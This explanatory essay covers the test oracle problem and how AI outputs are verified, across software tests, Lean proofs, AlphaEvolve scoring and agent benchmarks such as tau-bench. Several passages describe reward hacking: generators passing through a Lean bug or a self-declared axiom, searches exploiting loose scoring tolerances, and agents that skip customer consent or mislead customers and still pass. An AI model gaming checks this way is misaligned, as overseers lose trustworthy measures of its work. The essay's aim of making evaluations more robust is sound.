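A test needs an oracle, a source that supplies the right result. A person can work out by hand what `incr_list` should return for [3, 2, 1], but not what a program that simulates the air flow around a new wing should return, because engineers wrote the program to find that answer. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called such programs *non-testable* in 1982. The difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong for a given input is called the *test oracle problem*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys 694 publications on it.

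An oracle is called *sound* if everything it accepts is right, so a false pass shows that it is unsound. It is called *complete* if it accepts everything that is right, so a false fail shows that it is incomplete. In general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

The largest group of publications on oracles, 317 of them, concerns oracles based on formal specifications, which state what a program must do precisely enough for a machine to check. Most testers in industry have no such specification. They can derive an oracle from something else, such as an earlier version of the program, or look for behaviour that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash. When none of this is enough, a person has to judge whether the program behaved correctly.

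A person usually has to judge visual design. A test can confirm that a web page has a login button and that the button works. It can also compare a screenshot with a reference design, but that would reject every other good design. A more basic problem is that people disagree about which pages look good. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) includes a proof that no deterministic checker can be perfectly accurate on such tasks. If three of ten qualified judges dislike a page and the rest like it, a checker that always gives the same verdict for that page must disagree with at least three of them.

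### Substitutes for a stored answer

One substitute is a second, independently written program for the same job, which Barr and colleagues call a *pseudo-oracle*. The tester runs both programs on the same input and investigates any difference. With three or more programs, the tester can accept the majority answer. The method works only if the programs make different mistakes. Two programmers who misread a requirement in the same way will write programs that agree on the wrong answer. A reference program can also be wrong, as EvalPlus found for 11% of HumanEval's original solutions.

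*Regression testing*, as in SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests, uses the previous version of the same program as the oracle. The old version can't be used to check new features, and it is unreliable wherever its behaviour was wrong.

A tester can also check an *invariant*, a property that must hold every time the program runs. A sorting program must return its numbers in ascending order, and they must be the same numbers it received. The first rule alone would accept a program that always returned an empty list. Together the rules accept all correct answers and no others, so a tester can check the program on a million random lists without storing the expected outputs.

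Few programs have rules as complete as those for sorting. A tool called Daikon finds likely invariants by running a program many times and keeping the candidate rules that were never broken. If every trial input were positive, Daikon might wrongly report that inputs are always positive. People are supposed to remove such errors, but in one study that Barr and colleagues cite, people misclassified half of the incorrect invariants.

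### Metamorphic relations

An invariant applies to a single execution, while a *metamorphic relation* connects the outputs of two or more executions on related inputs. It can therefore reveal a fault even when nobody knows what any of the outputs should be. T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 1998, and *Metamorphic Relation Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a mainstream answer to the oracle problem.

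The standard example is a program that calculates sines. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, ask whether −0.5365 is the right output for sin(12). Few people could say. But every correct sine program must satisfy this relation:

```
sin(x) = sin(π − x)
```

To test a program that computes sine, the tester picks a value of x, runs the program on x and on π − x, and compares the two outputs, allowing for rounding. *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004) gives an example in degrees, so π becomes 180. The program returns 0.8415 for 57.3 degrees and 0.8402 for 122.7 degrees. The outputs should be equal, so at least one is wrong, but the relation doesn't show which.

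Chen, Kuo and colleagues also describe an experiment with a faulty sine program. It gave the right answer for all five angles whose sines people commonly know, such as 0 and π/2. The researchers then applied ten metamorphic relations to each of those angles, and the program failed half of the 50 checks. Two of the relations never detected the fault, so a tester should use several.

Passing is also weaker evidence than failing. A program that returns 0 for every input satisfies sin(x) = sin(π − x). It fails another of the ten relations, sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, but any fixed set of relations may leave some fault undetected.

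Relations need not be equations between numbers. For example, adding a word to a search query should not produce more results. In a network of two-way roads, the shortest route from A to B should be as long as the shortest route from B to A. Chen, Kuo and colleagues report that, in an experiment on 21 faulty versions of a route-finding program, swapping A and B revealed more faults than the other relations tried. They attribute this to the search from B exploring the network in a very different order, which makes a fault less likely to affect both searches in the same way.

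### The gap in cost between checking and solving

A person may have to try many combinations of numbers to solve a Sudoku puzzle, but they can check a finished grid by looking only at its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this gap *asymmetry of verification* in the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. An evaluator can run many trials because checking each attempt adds little to the work of producing it.

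The gap varies by task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that language models were better at checking Sudoku answers, relative to their skill at solving, than at checking recalled facts. Someone who doesn't know a country's capital can't check an answer without looking it up.

Matrix multiplication has a shortcut for checking if a tiny risk of error is acceptable, although the same paper gives it as a task with none. Suppose a program claims that C is the product of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, A and B. Computing the product in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s compares A(Bx) with Cx for a random list x of zeros and ones, which takes about 3 million. A wrong C passes this check at most half the time, so it passes 20 independent checks less than once in a million. The amount of computation needed for checking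 therefore depends partly on whether anyone has found a clever check.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three language models judged the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This shows some ability to find errors, but less than the comparison suggests, because a model that called every step correct would judge the same share correctly as it had written correctly.

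Checking code for security can be harder than writing it. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) notes that proving code has no security flaws can take a full audit or formal verification, even when the code is easy to write. The same problem affects the software example in Wei's essay, which contrasts the years that engineers need to build a website like Instagram with the short time that any layperson needs to see whether it works. The layperson's check looks easy because it covers so little. It can show that photographs load, but not whether strangers can read private messages or whether the site would survive a million simultaneous visitors.

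### Who pays to make a task checkable

Software is often much easier to check than to write only because someone did work beforehand. Reading an unfamiliar program closely enough to trust it can take as long as writing one, but running a finished test suite takes minutes. An answer key does the same for a mathematics competition, where checking a bare final answer without the key is almost as hard as solving the problem. The essay *Rethinking Verifiability* calls such material *privileged information* because the person solving the problem doesn't have it.

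A benchmark score is a limited guide for a user with a new bug, because the evaluator has hidden tests for bugs that somebody has already fixed and the user has no such tests.

Preparing a task for automatic testing saves money if the task is used in enough trials. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to prepare a task, as with FrontierCode, and a reviewer would otherwise spend half an hour on each submission. Ignoring computing costs, the tests become cheaper than the reviewer after 80 trials. A benchmark that gives the task to ten generators eight times each reaches that number immediately, but a company that needs one program written once would spend less on a reviewer.

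SWE-bench got its tests almost free from open-source projects, and the expense came later, from screening and auditing them. Developers who write a benchmark from scratch pay experts at the start. AI companies also buy checkable tasks for training. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says a replica website for agents to practise on costs about $20,000, and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain cite a news report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. If nobody wants to buy tasks in a field, fewer will be made, even if they would be easy to check.

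### Fresh copies and harmless failures

A harness can give each trial its own exact copy of a software project and delete the copy afterwards. Every generator then starts from the same point, and one trial can't affect the next. The formula for pass@k assumes that trials are independent, which they would not be if the second began with the half-finished repair left by the first.

Isolation protects other computers from the generator and keeps the generator from looking up the answers. When Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, blocked access to the project history and restricted internet use on SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

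Even software environments are difficult to keep identical. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models because of infrastructure problems. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic found that infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks when it strictly enforced the recommended limits on memory and processing power, and 0.5% when it removed the limits. Increasing resources to about three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes. Increasing them further made some tasks easier by letting the model use heavier methods, such as installing large libraries. Scores obtained under different limits are therefore not directly comparable.

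A program that depends on a live outside service is harder to evaluate. An agent that shops online faces prices and stock that change between trials, and its purchases are real. A replica of the store solves both problems but leaves out whatever its builders didn't think to copy.

A failed trial in an isolated copy wastes some computing time but does no other damage. Bjarnason and colleagues could therefore run 60,000 trials on SWE-bench Verified, most of them with models that failed more often than they succeeded. By contrast, a failed attempt to move a company's live customer records to a new database could destroy the records. Programmers rehearse such a move on a copy, and an evaluator can do the same, but the rehearsal won't include customers who place orders during the move.

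### Verdicts that repeat

Most functional tests give the same result each time they run on the same program. Flaky tests may not, so a score that includes them partly measures the test harness. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that flaky tests are difficult to find by reading their code, because flakiness also depends on the environment.

*Concurrent* programs, which do several things at once, lack this property by nature. Suppose two parts of a program, called threads, each read a shared counter that starts at 0, add 1 and write the result back. If both read 0 before either writes, both write 1, and one addition is lost. The six steps can happen in 20 orders, and only the two in which one thread finishes before the other starts give the right total of 2. In practice, such short threads nearly always run one after the other, so a test may pass thousands of times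 before the fault appears.

In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) replaced tests with *model checking*, in which a tool called Java PathFinder systematically works through the possible orders of the threads' steps. The number of orders grows very quickly, and two threads of ten steps each already have 184,756. The researchers therefore limited the number of threads and repetitions in each of their 115 problems, and told the generators about those limits. They also left out problems involving databases or user interfaces, which they could not check this way.

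To test the checker, the researchers read 115 of the 829 programs it had accepted and confirmed that 106 (92%) were correct. Four of the nine wrong programs passed incorrect values during execution. The checker looked mainly for general faults, such as crashes and threads stuck waiting for each other, so a program could avoid all of these and still compute the wrong thing. The review covered only accepted programs, so it doesn't show how often the checker rejected correct ones. It may have rejected some, because a submission also failed if the checker broke down or ran out of resources.

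The difficulty with performance tasks, where the goal is a faster program, is that running time varies with the processor, the memory and whatever else the computer is doing. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the human-written reference solutions of three benchmarks three times on each of four types of cloud computer. They counted the tasks where the reference solution was faster than the original program in all twelve runs, and the tasks where it also met the benchmark's own standard for a valid task every time.

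| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster every time | Met the standard every time | Median change in running time | Typical variation between replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% | 3.81 points |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% | 1.41 points |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% | 2.41 points |

SWE-Perf had the steadiest timings of the three but the fewest valid tasks. Its reference solutions barely changed the running time, so even small variations could hide the improvement or make it look like a slowdown. Chen, Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because SWE-Perf uses projects' ordinary unit tests, whereas the other two benchmarks use workloads designed to measure speed. Longer workloads help because a random delay of 5 milliseconds affects a 10-second test far less than a 10-millisecond one. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*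 (2026) switched to larger tests before comparing training methods.

Even good workloads give somewhat noisy measurements. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), the measured speed-up for a typical program varied by about 3%. Timing and judging added about 1.5 points of uncertainty to a generator's score, and complete runs differed by more, with a standard deviation of 2.5 to 4.4 points. Repetition reduces this kind of error, so an evaluation is still possible when verdicts vary, but it takes more runs.

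### A check that tracks what people want

Repeating a test doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. A program can pass the same tests every time and still be one that maintainers would reject, as METR's review of passing patches showed.

A test can measure a program's speed precisely and still mislead, because a program can run faster by skipping part of its work. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) found that large speed-ups could come from shortcuts in the workload, programs fitted to the visible tests, or faults in the measurement. It therefore accepts a speed-up only after correctness checks and a review by a performance expert.

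This property is the hardest to confirm, because the test harness can't provide the evidence. Someone has to compare its results with an independent judgement of the same programs, as METR did. The comparison also goes out of date when generators change, since a new generator may have learned to pass the tests without solving the task.

### Verifier's law

Wei's essay bases *verifier's law*, a prediction about training, on the gap between checking and solving. The law states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable, but evaluation needs only some of them.

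| Condition | What it means | Does evaluation need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees which solutions are good | Yes, or the score depends on who judges |
| Fast to verify | A check takes a few seconds | No, but slow checks limit the number of trials |
| Scalable to verify | Many checks can run at the same time | No, for the same reason |
| Low noise | The verdict closely follows the quality of the solution | Partly, because random errors average out but consistent ones don't |
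| Continuous reward | The check can rank many solutions to one problem | No, because pass or fail is enough to compute a rate |

Training differs from evaluation mostly in the number of checks it needs. If each check took an expert an hour, an evaluation with 300 trials would keep one person busy for about eight weeks, and training with a million attempts would take 500 working years.

Training also needs some successes to learn from. If a generator solves a task once in a million attempts and the check reports only pass or fail, a thousand attempts will almost certainly all get the same failing result. An evaluator can conclude that the success rate is probably below 0.3%, but training has nothing to reinforce. A continuous score helps by rewarding the less bad attempts, but someone then has to decide how to combine the scores. Eight systems appear on the leaderboards of both GSO and SWE-fficiency,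 and Chen, Sun and colleagues found that the two leaderboards order 9 of the 28 possible pairs differently. In SWE-fficiency, a system's ten worst tasks can account for more than half the weight in its score.

Errors in the tests also affect evaluation and training differently. Tests that randomly reject a quarter of correct programs would give a perfect generator a score of 75%, which is a serious measurement error. Training could still work, because correct programs would pass far more often than wrong ones. If a generator occasionally uses a shortcut to pass the tests without solving the task, its score barely changes, but training can make the shortcut more common.

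Part of the law is circular unless "possible to solve" is defined independently of what AI can solve. For example, a task might be to recover a random 128-bit key from its hash, a code that is easy to compute from the key but practically impossible to reverse. A right answer exists, and a computer can check a guess almost instantly, but trying every key at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10^19 years. This task is a counterexample to the law if "possible" means that a solution exists. If it means that AI can find the solution, the law predicts only that AI will solve the tasks it is able to solve.

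Wei also forecasts, more narrowly, that within the next few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. Guessing the key doesn't meet the fifth, because a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. The forecast has a rough deadline, so it could turn out to be false, though someone could still defend it by declaring an unsolved problem unsolvable.

The essay's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for solutions by repeated guessing and checking. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A computer can easily check that the 11 fit without overlapping and rank two arrangements by size. These checks can show that an arrangement beats the previous record, but not that it is the smallest possible. The problem therefore clearly meets Wei's conditions only if the goal is to improve on the record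 rather than to find the smallest hexagon.

The claim that ease of training rises with verifiability is easier to test, but the essay's evidence for it is weak. Wei notes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. Wei also explains that benchmarks without the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. The popular ones therefore include almost no hard-to-verify tasks for comparison.

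How much effort companies put in also matters. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a summary of a talk by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, cites the improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a sign that ability depends on what laboratories choose to train on. Companies may choose programming because it is checkable, as the law would suggest, or because customers pay for it. A fair test of the law would rate tasks for verifiability in advance, then compare progress on tasks with similar starting scores and spending.

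Models can also be trained on hard-to-verify tasks. Developers can collect human judgements and train a second model to predict them, as *Rethinking Verifiability* describes, and then use its predictions as the reward. Karpathy's view is milder than Wei's law and fits this better. He thinks AI can eventually automate everything, and that verifiability mainly determines the order in which tasks are automated.

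### Applying the properties to other fields

Other fields can have these properties in a different form. A proof checker, for example, checks a mathematical proof without running it as an ordinary program, and a laboratory experiment can test an answer soundly, though not quickly or cheaply. In the table below, a property is necessary if an automatic score is misleading without it, no matter how many trials the evaluator runs. A property is helpful if the evaluator can make up for its absence with more time, money or care.

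| Property | Question to ask about the field | Necessary or helpful |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can run or examine the output | Can a machine observe whether the result works? | Necessary |
| The goal is separate from any one solution | Could two very different answers both succeed? | Necessary |
| An oracle exists | Where does the right answer come from, and who has checked it? | Necessary, though a partial oracle still catches many errors |
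| Checking is much cheaper than solving | What does a verdict cost, including the preparation? | Helpful |
| The environment can be copied and reset | Does every trial start from the same state? | Helpful, since random assignment and more trials can offset differences |
| The environment is isolated | Can the generator reach the answers or alter the grading? | Necessary |
| The verdict is repeatable | Would the same answer get the same verdict tomorrow, on another machine? | Helpful, since repetition averages out random variation |
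| A failed trial does no harm | What could a bad attempt damage? | Helpful, since simulation or supervision can limit the damage |
| The check tracks what people want | Do informed people accept the answers that pass? | Necessary |
| The check can rank imperfect answers | Can it tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt? | Helpful, mainly for training |

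## Other fields where a machine can decide

Running a program shows what it does, so a test harness can grade it without a human judge. A machine can also grade three other kinds of work. A proof checker can examine every step of a mathematical proof, a scoring program can measure a geometric arrangement, and a script can inspect a database after an agent has used it. These checks have most of the properties that make software tests work, but their errors have different sources.

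### What a proof checker verifies

*Lean* is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. Its *kernel*, a small core program, checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions, earlier steps or a short list of basic assumptions called axioms. If any step doesn't, it rejects the proof.

A proof can cover every input to a program, while a test suite tries only some of them. For example, `incr_list` adds 1 to every number in a list. A programmer can state in Lean that for every input list, the output has the same length and each of its numbers is 1 more than the number in the same place in the input. The proof first shows that this holds for the empty list, then that if it holds for some list, it still holds after another number is added at the front. Every list can be built this way, so the program is correct for all of them, as long as the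 statement includes everything the task requires.

The kernel accepts any valid proof, however different it is from the one a mathematician would have written. Checking a proof also takes much less work than finding one. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), one checker gets through all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Very large proofs can need more computing power. The mathematician who tried to compile Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines of code, ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory (Xena Project, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

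The kernel is a program too, so it can have bugs, and AI systems found several in 2026. Lean now comes with four more checkers, and users can run a proof through all of them, which makes a bug in one less likely to let a false proof through. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, together with a proof that the axioms and theorems it accepts cannot contradict each other, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), by the engineer who supervised that work, describes how people used con-leche in November to recheck the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

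However, generators have benefited from faults outside the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an old bug that let a search command report success even though the kernel had never checked the result. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. A generator could also declare the theorem as a new axiom and cite that axiom as its proof. The tool comparator rejects proofs that use axioms outside an approved list, and the Lean project uses it to verify entries on its public leaderboard.

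### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel compares a proof with a formal statement, so somebody first has to translate the original question into Lean. This step is called *formalisation*, and language models now do much of it. The Xena Project blog gives this example of a bad translation:

```
for all natural numbers a, b, c and n,
if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ
```

Suppose a Lean statement says that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In a benchmark, this mistake would cause false fails, because even a generator that could prove Fermat's theorem could not prove this statement.

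Other mistakes make a problem too easy. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, shows a translation of the claim that every prime above 2 is odd that covers only primes equal to 4. No such primes exist, so the statement is *vacuous*, meaning it is true only because it applies to nothing, and the kernel accepts a one-line proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also found translations that drop half of the question. One problem requires proving an inequality and finding when its two sides are equal, but the Lean version includes only the inequality.

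Some errors come from Lean's conventions. To keep every operation defined, Lean defines division by zero as 0 and stops subtraction of natural numbers at 0, so 2 − 3 is 0. As a result, the seemingly obvious rule (a − b) + b = a is false for a = 2 and b = 3, because the left side equals 3.

### How often formal statements are wrong

One of the most widely used benchmarks for theorem proving is miniF2F, a set of 488 competition-style problems released in 2021. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) compared its formal statements with the original problems and found discrepancies in more than half. Some of these are simplifications rather than outright errors, so the share of unusable problems is lower. When an AI system had to read each problem in ordinary language, formalise it and prove it, the best accuracy rose from 40% on the original benchmark to 70% on a corrected version. Errors remained despite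 repeated use, and *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) notes that researchers reported five more as late as April 2025.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched automatically for faults in 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. Their software gave 4,833 warnings. It backed 398 of these with firm evidence, such as numbers that disprove the statement or a proof that its conditions can never be met. They warn against reading either count as an error rate, because several of the versions contain the same problems and many warnings are false alarms. The software also can't detect when a statement is sound but answers a different question.

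Careful human review also misses errors. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested how well AI systems formalise 227 statements from mathematics textbooks. The majority of its human reviewers accepted at least three translations that Lean later showed to be unfaithful. The study's automatic review missed about one in six of the errors people had confirmed.

How much work this review takes depends on the theorem. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that formal proof suits human oversight because a person need only check that the formal statement means what it should, rather than follow hundreds of pages of argument. The Riemann hypothesis suits this approach well because Mathlib already defines it. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently proved in Lean, is harder to check because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them not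 yet in Mathlib. The Xena Project's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and considers the successful proof the best evidence that they are correct. That is reasonable, because a mistake in a definition will often make a theorem false and so impossible to prove, but a successful proof offers little protection against a mistake that makes the theorem easier.

### The Lean code in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

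In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to the Xena Project. OpenAI has withdrawn three because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

A paper's Lean code doesn't always check its main result. The Xena Project counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the Lean statements with the written ones for many of the other papers, although the Xena Project saw no reason to expect mismatches.

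A formal proof can also differ from the written one. OpenAI's papers include a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", meaning some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written argument. The mismatch doesn't put the theorem in doubt if the formal statement is right, since any valid proof establishes it. But it matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument or reuse one of its steps, because the kernel has not checked that argument.

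Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that doing so is harder than the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will ever stop. This rules out an automatic check of formalisation that always works. It doesn't prevent people from settling the meaning of a particular theorem, because the result concerns all possible texts.

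### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Formal proof can also replace tests for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project took a few weeks. Earlier projects were far slower. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about twenty person-years.

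Many libraries already have *fuzz tests*, short programs that feed random bytes to the library and check whether it crashes. The project used software to turn 239 of these tests into theorems, which avoided writing new statements by hand. Each theorem is that the test program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so it is impossible to test them all. The project compiled the libraries with extra checks that turn a memory error into a crash, so the theorems also rule out memory errors. Claude wrote the proofs, typically about 600,000 lines each, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean, checked them. When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version.

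Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, object that a fuzz test uses a library in only one way. They illustrate this with a small library they made up, which opens a block of data, reads pieces of it on request and closes it. Its fuzz test opens the data, reads once and closes it, and a proof shows that this sequence never crashes. But if a program opens 64 bytes and requests 40 bytes twice, only 24 remain after the first read. The library should reduce the second request to 24, but it compares the request with the full 64 bytes and lets it through. It then reads 16 bytes beyond the end of the data, which is a common security flaw. The proof is correct but misses this flaw because no theorem covers a second read.

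Although the proof covers every input to the fuzz test, it leaves a new kind of coverage gap because the test doesn't exercise every use of the library. Lim and colleagues propose test programs that turn their input into any permitted sequence of library calls, so that one proof would cover all proper uses. They have released such programs for 29 libraries as a challenge. Nobody yet knows how many can be proved, because the prover must handle call sequences of any length.

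The theorems have other limits. A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Some fuzz tests check for this by compressing data and confirming that it decompresses to the original. The proofs also assume a formal model of Linux and a RISC-V processor running a single-threaded program, so they don't directly cover versions compiled for the processors in most laptops and phones.

### Constructions scored by a program

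In some problems, the goal is to find an object whose quality a program can measure. Google's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to write and modify programs that build such objects. A scoring program measures each object, and the language model then modifies the programs that built the best ones.

One of its problems was the *kissing number*, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. Suppose a generator proposes the 12 points with one coordinate equal to 0 and the other two equal to 1 or −1, such as (1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Each point gives the direction of one ball from the centre. The balls fit if no two points are closer to each other than the farthest point is from the centre. The check goes like this:

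1. Every point has a squared distance from the centre of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.
2. There are 66 pairs of points. The closest pairs, such as (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), have a squared distance of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.
3. Since 2 is not less than 2, the balls touch but don't overlap, and the arrangement is valid.

The same check works in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls in 2025, one more than the previous record. A computer has to compare 175,528 pairs, which takes well under a second. If all the coordinates are whole numbers, rounding can't affect the result, so the check has no false passes or false fails.

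A program that only printed 593 stored points would have met every requirement of the kissing problem. In ordinary programming, storing the answers is cheating because users will supply other inputs, but the kissing problem has no other inputs. The scoring program checks everything that was wanted, so the aim is to produce output that passes it.

A high test score is weaker evidence when the output has to work on new cases. AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, and its developers scored candidate rules on records of past workloads. A rule could have scored well by fitting the quirks of those records. The better evidence comes from actual use, where Google reports that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

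Success on one construction is also weak evidence of how the generator would do on others. To measure that, an evaluator needs a success rate over a collection of problems, as in programming. AlphaEvolve's developers tested it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Some of the matches may partly reflect recall, because the known constructions may have been in the language model's training data. Recall is a much less likely explanation for a result better than any published one.

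Scoring programs can also contain loopholes, and a search that tries thousands of candidates is likely to find them. If a program allowed balls to overlap by a millionth of their width to make room for rounding errors, the search would produce balls that overlap by that amount. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues describe such behaviour in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), where they applied AlphaEvolve to a larger set of problems. In some cases the scoring program tested a condition only at selected points, and the system found functions that broke the condition between those points. The usual remedies are exact arithmetic and a separate, stricter check of the winning result.

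### Checking what an agent leaves behind

When an agent changes a customer's order or fills in a spreadsheet, an evaluator can inspect the stored data afterwards, even though there is no program or proof to check. This check shares one of the main strengths of functional tests because it leaves the agent free to take any route through the software.

In tau-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that introduced pass^k, an agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky keys, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no full-size clicky keyboard with a backlight is available, the customer will take one without. The grading works as follows:

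1. The harness gives the agent a fresh copy of the shop's database.
2. The agent talks to the customer, looks up the order and calls functions that change the database.
3. The harness takes another fresh copy and makes the exchange that the task's author recorded as correct.
4. It compares the two databases, and the agent fails if they differ.
5. If the customer also asked for information, such as a price, the harness looks for it in the agent's messages.

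Comparing databases takes almost no time and gives the same result every time. It also detects harmful side effects, such as cancelling another customer's order. But the shop's rules require the agent to get explicit consent before changing a customer's order. An agent that skips this step leaves the same database as one that asks, so it passes when it should fail. An agent that misleads the customer about the delivery date could also pass.

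False fails occur when more than one outcome is acceptable. If two keyboards in the shop met the customer's wishes, an agent that picked the one not recorded as the correct answer would fail. The benchmark's designers tried to write tasks with only one right outcome, but the model playing the customer may still omit a preference, and the agent will then fail although it did what it was told.

### Passing by doing nothing

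Some of tau-bench's airline customers ask for something the airline's rules forbid. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried an agent that returned only empty responses, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

In the airline part, an agent can pass 19 of the 50 tasks (38%) by leaving the database unchanged. If it did so and handled only 40% of the other 31 correctly, it would score 63%, which is a poor measure of how well it can change a booking. The refusals may deserve credit, since knowing when to refuse is part of the job, but the database ends up the same whether the agent explains its refusal politely or says nothing.

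An agent that does nothing can't pass a SWE-bench task, because every task includes a fail-to-pass test, which the unchanged program fails. When the right answer is to change nothing, no such test on the database is possible, so the evaluator needs a second check, such as whether the agent told the customer that the change is not allowed. At the least, evaluators can report the score of an agent that does nothing, which takes almost no effort to measure.

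Zhu and colleagues published this result in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, which introduces the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*. Its first two parts cover *task validity*, meaning that an agent can solve each task if and only if it has the intended skill, and *outcome validity*, meaning that the check passes if and only if the task has been done. The third part covers what the benchmark's makers disclose. Of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined, seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and eight did not disclose known problems. The faults changed an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms. Using the checklist to help repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%.

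### OSWorld and SaaS-Bench

OSWorld (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives agents 369 tasks on a desktop computer, such as editing a document or changing a browser setting. A separate script for each task checks the resulting files or settings. The agent works in a virtual machine that can be reset, but some tasks use live websites, which cannot be reset. After several sites changed their layout or addresses, some scripts looked for page elements that no longer existed, so an agent could complete a task correctly and still fail. Zhu and colleagues found this problem in 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. OSWorld's maintainers released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025.

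*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids live websites by running 23 real open-source business applications on the evaluator's own computers, with fixed versions and starting data. The 106 tasks resemble office work. All but seven involve at least two applications, and most take more than 100 steps. The agent can use only the browser, so it cannot directly access the databases or the grading scripts.

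Shi and colleagues divide each task into weighted checkpoints of three types. Some read stored data, such as a database record, and others match text in a document against fixed rules. When neither check is possible, for example when the agent has to write a report, a language model judges the result. Experts carried out every task and compared the outcome with the grading script before accepting the task.

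| Model | Average checkpoint score | Tasks with every checkpoint passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.0% | 3.8% |

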